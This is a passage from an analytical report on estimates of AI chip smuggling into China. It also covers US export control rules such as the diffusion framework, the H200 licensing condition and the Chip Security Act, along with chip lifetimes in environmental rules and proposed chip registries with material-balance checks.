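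A criminal case in Singapore provides a check on one of Epoch AI's smaller entries, the 10,000 chips it lists for Aperia International. Prosecutors charged a man whose two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips per server, that is about 7,300 chips. Aperia may have had other customers, so both figures could be right.

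### Starting from sellers in China

The resale estimate ignores these cases and starts from the Chinese market:

chips per year = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through sellers

Estimates of the number of sellers come from news reports. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. It generally assumes that each seller handles 204 to 12,000 chips a year (95% interval). It also assumes that sellers handle only about 82% of smuggled chips (57% to 96%), because some companies arrange their own supply and reporters are unlikely to hear of it.

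Taking the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 75 sellers with 1,570 chips each in 2024. Together they would handle 118,000 chips, which implies 144,000 smuggled chips in total. But a few very large sellers can raise the average well above this midpoint. If volumes follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a long upper tail, the average is about 2,700 chips per seller and the smuggled total is 247,000.

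For April to July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, Epoch AI includes sellers moving chips at a rate of up to 40,000 a year. The Financial Times had reported that one seller moved almost $400 million worth of chips in those months. The simulation also includes good and bad years that affect all sellers together. If it drew each seller's volume separately, the errors would mostly cancel out and the interval would be too narrow.

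The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It is a useful check because it depends little on the case table, but it assumes that sellers told reporters the truth about their business. It could also count a chip twice if one seller supplies another.

### Does averaging justify a narrower interval?

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because it has more specific evidence. The combined interval is narrower because an extreme draw from one estimate is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other.

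For example, suppose each side's estimate is equally likely to be 200,000, 500,000 or 1.4 million. Only one of the nine equally likely pairs averages 200,000 and only one averages 1.4 million, so the chance of each extreme falls from a third to a ninth. The median also rises, from 500,000 to 800,000, because a single high estimate pulls up the average of its pair. This explains why Epoch AI's combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale median, even though that side has the lower weight.

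The narrowing is justified if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. That is partly true here, since the detection rate does not directly affect the number of sellers. However, five small cases appear in both estimates, and some of the chips that the Financial Times described may be the same ones as in the Supermicro case. Both estimates also depend on journalists, so both could be too low if reporters systematically miss one kind of buyer.

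With an assumed weight of 60% on diversion, unrelated errors give approximately the published interval. If the errors were fully related, so that a high result on one side always came with a high result on the other, the interval would run from about 200,000 to 1.9 million, with a median of about 600,000. The truth is probably somewhere between these two assumptions, so the published interval is somewhat too narrow.

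### Why similar estimates are weak confirmation

CNAS made the first of the main public estimates. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI compares their medians with its own, using slightly different rounding for CNAS:

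| Year | Other estimate | Chips | H100e | Epoch AI, chips | Epoch AI, H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's chip counts are 24% higher for 2024 and 30% higher for 2025, but its H100e figures are 54% higher in both years. The H100e gap is larger because Epoch AI assumes that more of the 2024 chips were Hoppers instead of A100s, and that more of the 2025 chips were Blackwells.

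The estimates are fairly close, but they share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk's cumulative total is CNAS's 140,000 for 2024 plus its own 312,000 for 2025. ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's chips as one H100e, although some were A100s. With Epoch AI's conversion, the total would be 415,000. Epoch AI's resale estimate takes most of its ranges for 2024 from CNAS. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both use the Financial Times report and the Supermicro case, and news of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000. If CNAS misjudged the size of the market, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

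CNAS also did a rough check without its model. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the quantities sellers stated implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers could be advertising the same chips, or chips they don't yet have. The listings also measure the stock for sale at one time rather than the number of chips that entered China during the year.

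People also express smuggling as a share of China's computing power, but some include chips used remotely. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e is about a third of the computing power inside China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, says that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's total. ChinaTalk's figures put the same two categories at 52%, with more than two-thirds of that coming from remote use.

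### Megaspeed's missing chips

The Megaspeed entry comes from a stock check, which compares a company's purchases with the chips at its sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference is

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs

A gap in such a check is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where the chips went. Some could have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia hadn't visited. The New York Times reported that a US official who visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, according to Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*.

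Part of the gap may also come from the two counts having different dates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays a Bloomberg finding that imports continued after Nvidia said it had cut the company off. $787 million would buy about 23,000 GPUs at the $34,000 per GPU implied by Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports. If the import total included that many GPUs that arrived after the inspections, they would explain almost half of the gap.

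A difference in units could explain even more of the gap. If the import figure counted both dies in each Blackwell package while Nvidia counted packages, 50,000 Blackwells among the 86,000 GPUs would account for all of it. Nothing in the reporting suggests this happened, but a proper check would have to rule it out.

Megaspeed denies transferring chips illegally. It says inspections and reviews by US and Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no evidence that it did, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. On 12 November 2026 it announced that an American law firm would conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. Malaysia's trade ministry replied the next day that it "has never cleared" the company, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. The ministry and Malaysian customs are checking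 whether anyone re-exported the chips that Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported.

The census could settle much of the dispute if it listed serial numbers and covered every site on the same date. Megaspeed has not said how many GPUs it owns.

Purchases alone aren't enough to estimate how many chips are smuggled. In a much larger estimate, The Information reported that at least 240,000 chips worth $7.5 billion had moved to China through Megaspeed and linked companies since 2023. According to Mint, this includes $4.6 billion of imports through Megaspeed and another $2 billion through Speedmatrix. But $4.6 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed reportedly imported, including the GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. The Financial Times attributes $4.6 billion of imports to Speedmatrix alone, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*,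 so adding the two companies' totals may count some chips twice.

Serial numbers provide better evidence about individual chips. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the server maker Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025. One rack adds almost nothing to the total, but a random sample of traced chips could replace the guess about the detection rate. If 25 of 100 smuggled chips in the sample came from cases investigators already knew about, the detection rate would be about 25%.

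### Trade records and a much higher estimate

Customs data provides a check that doesn't rely on indictments or sellers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price and chip mix assumed for Supermicro, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e. Some of it may be ordinary servers, or goods that the two countries classify differently. But if most of it is AI chips, this route alone accounts for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median, which makes a total near the bottom of the interval less likely.

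Records of individual shipments capture far less. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian trade data. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

In November 2026 SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, excluding chips designed to comply with the rules. It didn't give a number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the power figure to between 1.5 and 2.1 million GPUs by assuming that it covers only the chips themselves. If it also includes their share of the servers and network, the number is much lower:

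| What the 1.5 gigawatts covers | If all are Hoppers | If all are B200s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips alone | 2.1 million H100e | 3.75 million H100e |
| Chips, servers and network | 1.0 million H100e | 1.8 million H100e |

Even the lowest result is above Epoch AI's median, though inside its interval. Chips that arrived in 2026, which Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover, could explain part of the difference. SemiAnalysis says the US Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion about the scale of smuggling. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only chips and most of them arrived by the end of 2025, Epoch AI's upper limit of 1.6 million is probably too low.

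## How governments use the estimates in export controls and other rules

Since January 2025, US officials have written two limits on the volume of AI chip exports: a cap on computing power for most countries and a ceiling on sales to China. Both limits are exact numbers, but officials did not explain either one with an estimate of how long chips last.

### The country caps of January 2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the final days of the Biden administration. The framework required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, but generally exempted companies from 18 allies if they certified that they met certain conditions. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained subject to stricter rules. Every other country received a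 default allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027.

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The allocation was therefore

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100e

BIS could double this for a country whose government promised to protect the chips.

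To enforce a cap on installed computing power, a regulator needs to know the stock of chips each country has in service. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the cap in its AI diffusion framework without estimating those stocks. It began counting exports in January 2025, so chips that a country already had didn't count against its allocation. A dashboard on the BIS page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* compared each allocation with the total processing performance licensed to date. But a license only permits an export, and the chips may arrive much later or never.

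Many chips also fell outside the cap. A single buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and BIS counted only licensed amounts against a country's allocation. Ten buyers that each received this maximum for three years would have received 51,000 H100e in total, slightly more than the whole allocation. Approved data center companies had separate limits. An approved company headquartered in an allied country with 1 million H100e worldwide could have placed 7% of that, or 70,000 H100e, in a single capped country.

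The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a better basis for its limits on approved companies from outside the allied group, which rose from 40,000 H100e per company and country in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS derived these limits from the size and growth of training clusters, and set them about 12 months behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. Given the 2027 limit, it must have expected those models to need about 320,000 H100e in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene had 510,000 in March 2026. The forecast was probably too low, although a data center of that size doesn't necessarily use all its chips for one training run.

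In April 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the framework "poorly calibrated" and "uninformed by accurate data" (SIA, 2025). The association's members stood to lose sales, but the criticism is fair for the country cap, because BIS presented no analysis to support the 790 million figure, and less fair for the company limits.

The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, days before exporters had to comply, so the caps were never tested in practice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of withdrawal and a replacement.

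### What a cap assumes about retirement

A cap on cumulative imports counts every imported chip, even those no longer in use. The importer can't replace a chip that fails, so the number of chips in use falls below the cap. A cap on the installed base lets owners replace chips they lose.

BIS chose the second kind. Under its framework, chips stopped counting after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". The table below shows the difference this would have made for a country that installed its full 50,000 H100e on 1 January 2025, based on the loss rates from the earlier stock calculations.

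| Loss rate | Stock at the end of 2027 under an import cap | Total imports by then under an installed-base cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% a year | 48,500 | 51,500 |
| 9% a year | 37,700 | 63,500 |
| Constant rate of 0.3 | 20,300 | 95,000 |

Evidence on young chips favors the first row, so the two kinds of cap would have had almost the same effect through 2027. The difference would have grown if BIS had kept the cap long enough for owners to start retiring old chips.

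Allowing replacements also gives owners a reason to overstate their losses. BIS did not give a normal failure rate that officials could have used to check owners' claims. With such a rate, an owner who reported losing 20% of its new chips in a year would have stood out, since replacement rates on the Delta supercomputer were about 1% or less.

Under a literal reading of the wording, a chip resold to a neighbor in the same country would also have stopped counting, even though it would still be working there. And "loss" could cover a smuggled chip, which would have let an owner who diverted chips import more.

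### H20 and H200 sales to China

The US government began requiring a license for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow sales again, but few sales followed. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* reports H20 revenue of only about $50 million in Nvidia's third fiscal quarter. At $12,000 each, that is roughly 4,200 chips, or the equivalent of 600 H100s. An analyst who assumed that permission would lead to large deliveries would have badly overestimated China's imports.

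President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would also allow sales of the much faster H200, with 25% going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse such exports with a case-by-case review, and set a volume condition for each product:

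TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The US total covers the period from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the license application. This condition requires figures on cumulative shipments by product and destination, which exporters must supply and know much better than outsiders do. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of what exporters certify.

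One of the rule's stated aims is to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The 50% condition can't ensure that, because it compares sales of only one product. The rule also contains no estimate of China's chip stock or domestic output, and it doesn't account for retirement. Even for the H200, the ratio of chips in use could rise above 50%. If US customers bought 1 million H200s and Chinese customers bought 500,000, the two stocks would be equal once American owners had retired half of theirs, assuming Chinese owners kept all of theirs running.

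On 14 July, six months after the rule took effect, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He was referring to both mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Neither report gives the number of chips exported.

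Kessler's statement was plausible but quickly went out of date. Nvidia had planned to start deliveries by mid-February and expected the first orders to total 40,000 to 80,000 H200s, according to tportal's *Nvidia do sredine veljače namjerava započeti s isporukama H200 čipova Kini*, but Beijing had not approved any purchases when the company made that plan. Nvidia's next fiscal quarter began within two weeks of the hearing, and during that quarter the company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China. If all of these were H200s priced at $22,000 to $30,000, that is 80,000 to 109,000 chips.

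Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report of a much larger quantity, about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Even at $22,000 each, they would be worth $13.2 billion, more than five times the quarter's licensed sales. Nvidia may not have booked most of them as revenue, or the number may be wrong. If all 600,000 were licensed exports to China, the 50% condition would require US customers to have received at least 1.2 million H200s. That is possible, since Nvidia had sold 4 million Hoppers outside China by October 2025, but it has not said how many were H200s for American use.

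On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She didn't explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### The dispute over China's own output

The case for selling H200s depends on a prediction about Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that US officials came to think H200 sales could slow China's push for chip independence, as long as newer designs stayed off the market. Jensen Huang argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

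Opponents of selling chips to China focus on what China could do with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says chip exports are a question of "the future of military warfare". His committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for a bill to require licenses for certain chips and ban exports of the most powerful ones to countries of concern, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). White House adviser David Sacks opposed the bill, endorsing a post's claim that it would restrict the president's freedom to set policy.

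Huang and Amodei both have commercial interests here. Nvidia earns money from sales to China, and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

Much depends on how many chips China can make. The Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while Epoch AI uses 800,000, or 530,000 H100 equivalents. 600,000 H200s equal slightly more than a year of Huawei's output on Epoch AI's figure, or about four and a half years on the Commerce Department's, assuming the same mix of chips. The lower figure may not cover all of Huawei's output, but if it is right, it weakens the claim that Huawei could quickly fill the market itself.

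The other key question is whether imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Chinese factories can already sell everything they make, H200s add to China's computing power and barely slow domestic production. The smuggling trade suggests demand exceeds supply. But the Chinese government has restricted H200 imports and considered making companies buy Chinese chips alongside them, which suggests it expects imports to hurt domestic chipmakers.

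The immediate gain in computing power is currently easier to establish than the long-term effect on Huawei. The H200's age is a poor reason to dismiss that gain. In December 2025, Hopper chips, which include the H200, were the main processors in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters, according to an Institute for Progress report cited by Asianet Newsable.

### How a permitted volume would change China's stock

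Suppose China admitted 600,000 H200s in 2027, adding 600,000 H100e. The table assumes that 0.7 million H100e arrived in China in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025, including smuggled chips, for a total of 1.8 million at the end of 2025, and that all other sources supply 1.1 million a year from 2026 on. Each chip is counted at the end of every year, starting with the year it arrives, and leaves service after three or six counts.

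| End of year | Three-year life, without H200s | Three-year life, with H200s | Six-year life, without H200s | Six-year life, with H200s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 3.3 million | 3.9 million | 4.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 2029 | 3.3 million | 3.9 million | 6.2 million | 6.8 million |
| 2030 | 3.3 million | 3.3 million | 6.6 million | 7.2 million |
| 2032 | 3.3 million | 3.3 million | 6.6 million | 7.2 million |

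With a three-year life, the H200s raise the stock by 18% but are out of service by the end of 2030. With a six-year life, they raise it by 15% at first and 9% later, but provide twice as many years of service. If the United States allowed the same volume every year, the stock would eventually be 1.8 million H100e larger with three-year lives and 3.6 million larger with six-year lives.

A longer life is the safer assumption for chips in China, because replacements are hard to buy there. An official who assumed a three-year life would probably underestimate how much computing power a permitted shipment gives China.

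Chip lifetimes also affect what a temporary ban achieves. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill before Congress, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. If it became law in December 2026, an 18-month ban would end in mid-2028, about three and a half years after volume deliveries of Blackwell began. Epoch AI's median frontier lifespan is 3.9 years, so Chinese developers would probably get legal access only near the end of Blackwell's time at the frontier.

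None of these shipment limits covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to restrict this remote access, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. To enforce the rule, officials need to know who uses each chip.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to make sure authorities can check whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

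The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Both houses still had to pass the package, but they have passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

The relevant number is how many chips are no longer where their exporters sent them. Supporters of the Chip Security Act have mostly cited criminal cases. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, pointed to charges over "billions of dollars' worth" of smuggled chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. He appears to have been referring to the Supermicro case. "Billions" fairly describes the alleged $2.5 billion scheme, but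 prosecutors have specified only $510 million worth of diverted servers. The argument for checking chips' locations doesn't depend on the exact total.

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The committee's version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. That wording fits the deadline, because a new chip design probably couldn't reach customers before August 2028. Companies could meet a late-2027 deadline only with software, paperwork and inspections.

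The committee's version of the bill would let companies use methods such as audits of the buyer's site or software that makes a chip signal its location, and the Commerce Department would decide which methods count. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill doesn't force companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, and that the department could waive some requirements if they hurt American competitiveness.

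Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that the bill calls the audits "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming could borrow chips to fill a gap or hide illegally acquired ones.

The requirement only partly covers chips already sold. It applies when someone exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip abroad is not covered while it stays with its current owner, but legally reselling it within the same country would trigger the requirement. Chips in the United States are not covered until someone exports them. If sales keep growing quickly, most chips abroad would be covered within about two years of the start date, but the uncovered ones would include chips that had already been smuggled.

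In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it.

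Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the location of processors for US government audits. This suggests that location checks are feasible when customers cooperate, but it does not show whether the software would work against an owner who tries to trick it.

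### Official statistics on national computing power

A US executive order in October 2023 could have produced official data on large clusters. It required reports on clusters with fast networking and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. That threshold equals about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, the same computing power as the later default country cap. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even with perfect compliance, the reports would have missed every smaller cluster, including many that receive older chips after their use at the frontier.

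Ansari finds that compute thresholds in the United States and the European Union both depended on companies' self-reported figures. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold measures the total computation in a training run, so it doesn't show how many chips the developer owns. A thousand chips running for 100 days could do the same work as 10,000 chips running for ten days.

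The OECD has compared countries more simply, by counting the public cloud regions that offer AI chips. A cloud region is a group of data centers that a provider sells as one location. Governments can make this count from public listings, and it shows whether local companies can rent AI chips in their own country. But a region with 500 chips counts the same as one with 50,000, and private clusters are left out. A government could use the count to plan access to computing power, but would need a separate estimate of its chip stock to judge how much computing power it has.

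A statistical office could produce a national series by asking large data centers how many chips of each model they have in service at the end of each year, and how many they installed and removed. Analysts now have to infer these figures, but a government with authority over the sites could require them.

### Environmental assessment and electronic waste

Environmental rules also depend on chip lifetimes, because manufacturing causes emissions before a chip is used. In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured these emissions for five of Google's TPU models. They work at Google and had access to internal data on manufacturing and electricity use. They assumed that each machine stays in use for six years, which they call reasonable and in line with other work, but they didn't measure how long TPUs last.

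Making and transporting a TPU v6e, a chip released in 2024, and its share of the server emits the equivalent of 583 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The chip's share of emissions from constructing the data center adds 109 kilograms over six years. The building lasts about 20 years and can house several generations of chips, so the table keeps the building's yearly emissions per chip constant and spreads only the emissions from the chip and server over different lifetimes.

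| Service life | Machine, kg per year | Building, kg per year | Total, kg per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 194 | 18 | 212 |
| 6 years | 97 | 18 | 115 |
| 9 years | 65 | 18 | 83 |

Electricity causes 357 kilograms of emissions a year if Google gets credit for the clean energy it buys, or 960 if it doesn't. With that credit, manufacturing and construction account for 24% of yearly emissions over a six-year life and 37% over a three-year life. A regulator who compared two companies without adjusting for the lifetimes they assume could easily mistake an accounting choice for a difference in environmental performance.

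Using chips for longer doesn't always reduce emissions, however. For the same amount of computation, electricity for the older TPU v5e causes 295 grams of emissions, while the v6e causes 118 grams from electricity and 38 from manufacturing and construction. If the v6e lasted only three years, its total would rise to 188 grams, which is still lower. Replacing a v5e could cut emissions if the owner did the same work and switched off the old chip. If the owner kept both running to do more work, total emissions would increase.

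Schneider and colleagues explain that the standard method for corporate reporting assigns all of a machine's manufacturing emissions to the year of purchase, so its assumed lifetime does not affect the reported total. A regulator using those reports needs purchase data.

EU law requires more detailed reporting from individual sites. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report annually on matters including their energy use, water use and waste heat. Based on CoreWeave's power use per chip, 500 kilowatts could run about 340 GPUs. Satellites are said to detect data centers reliably above 10 megawatts, which is 20 times the reporting threshold. Operators don't have to list their AI chips or the chips' ages, and the public sees only combined figures. Still, governments could use the site reports to check estimates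 based on cooling equipment and satellite images.

For disposal, the EU's directive on waste electrical and electronic equipment makes producers responsible for financing collection and treatment. Each member state must meet a collection target, which it can calculate as

collection rate = weight collected this year ÷ average yearly weight sold in the previous three years

The target is 65%, or alternatively 85% of the waste generated. The 65% target is sensitive to how long equipment lasts. Suppose a country applied it to AI servers alone, and the weight sold grew by 20% a year. Collecting every retired server would give a rate of 82% if servers lasted three years, but only 48% if they lasted six, because the retired servers would date from a time when sales were much lower. The actual target covers all electrical equipment together, so a boom in AI servers would have a smaller effect.

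The directive's rules on exports of used equipment could be more useful for tracking chips than weight records, which can't show which chips a recycler destroyed. An exporter generally has to test each item and keep a record showing that it works. For used AI servers leaving the EU, those records could help distinguish servers sold abroad for further use from those that recyclers scrapped.

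## Accounting for every chip from factory to destruction

Existing rules produce separate records of events in a chip's life, such as its export, sale or delivery to a recycler. A chip registry would link these records by giving each chip an identity at the factory and listing its owner and location until it is destroyed. Most proposals for a registry come from researchers who want governments to be able to check whether other countries are keeping to an agreement on AI.

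### How the proposals developed

Yonadav Shavit described an early version of chip accounting in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on how one party could verify that another was not secretly training a large model. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare the copies on a sample of chips with the owner's account of its training. An owner could defeat this by using chips the inspectors didn't know about, so Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply chain to stop anyone from building up a large untracked stock.

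A year later, Sastry and colleagues argued that the registry would help governments fight smuggling even without a treaty. Makers and resellers would report every transfer, and each chip would carry a unique identifier.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how countries could start a registry by declaring their data centers and chips. Inspectors would then visit to check for a random sample of the listed chips. They rate the registry as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year to set up, although millions of chips already exist and they knew of no central record. They prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, because few of the world's tens of thousands of data centers hold AI chips and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites.

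By 2025 the registry was a standard part of such plans. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven included a registry of chip locations. One of the seven, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, also includes inspections of chip factories.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a registry of individual chips would help but isn't strictly necessary. Inspectors could instead check the owners and locations of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. Baker and colleagues want to oversee only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they would consider exempting small owners.

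### Following one chip through the registry

The most detailed rules for tracking chips are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025).

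Under the draft, tracking begins in the factory. A board's serial number identifies a processor only weakly, because technicians can move processors between boards. A chip can identify itself better by signing a reply with a secret key, as in a location check. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a capable state.

An owner who wants to move a chip must give 14 days' notice and get approval from the treaty's technical body, whose inspectors may watch the move. When a chip moves between countries, both governments coordinate its route and receipt with the technical body, so a chip that leaves one warehouse and never reaches the next should show up as a gap within weeks. Governments must also update their registers at least every 90 days.

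A broken chip stays on the register, counted as working, until the technical body certifies its destruction. The draft treaty forbids owners from destroying chips without supervision, because an owner who claimed to have shredded a chip could have hidden it. Selling salvaged parts requires permission for a similar reason.

Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to keep them away from repair shops. For example, if a repaired H100 sold for $10,000 and the repair cost $2,000, the owner would want about $8,000 for the broken chip. If 1% of a stock of 20.2 million H100s broke each year, buying all 202,000 would cost about $1.6 billion a year.

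Chips that no longer work are also harder to identify, because they can't produce a cryptographic signature to prove which chip they are. Inspectors would have to rely on markings on the package or on records from when the chip last worked.

### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors check records of uranium and plutonium with a material balance, and the same sum works for chips:

expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures − certified destruction

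unaccounted for = expected stock − stock counted

Suppose a data center starts the year with 50,000 chips, receives 12,000, sends away 3,000 and has 500 destroyed. It should end the year with 58,500. If inspectors count 58,380, then 120 are unaccounted for. Those chips may have been stolen, or they may have been sent for repair without anyone recording it.

Baker and colleagues suggest first asking the owner for an explanation, then investigating the site more closely, and in extreme cases demanding that the owner switch off its chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sometimes responds to an unclear result by redoing a nuclear facility's whole inventory, which it calls "time consuming and costly".

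Each chip model should have its own balance, because a surplus of one model can offset a shortage of another when both are counted in H100e. A site that had lost 1,000 H100s but held 400 more B200s than its records listed would appear to balance.

For the whole world, even a small percentage error is a large number of chips. An error of 1% on the 20.2 million H100e sold through 2025 is

20,200,000 × 0.01 = 202,000 H100e

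or about two-fifths of the estimated computing power of Stargate Abilene in March 2026. On the projected stock of 53 million at the end of 2026, the same error would be 530,000. Current estimates are not nearly accurate enough to rule out a gap of this size, since the range for Nvidia's sales alone is about 17% either way.

Manufacturers' records would make a registry's opening count much more accurate, because Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped. It knows much less about where they went after the first sale. Chip failures add more uncertainty every year. If 1% of chips fail annually, a registry that started with a perfect count but kept poor destruction records would soon have as many chips unaccounted for as one whose opening count was off by 1%.

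### What a random sample can find

Inspectors don't have to count every chip to test whether the register is accurate. If a share m of the listed chips is missing and inspectors look for n chips chosen at random, then

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − m)^n

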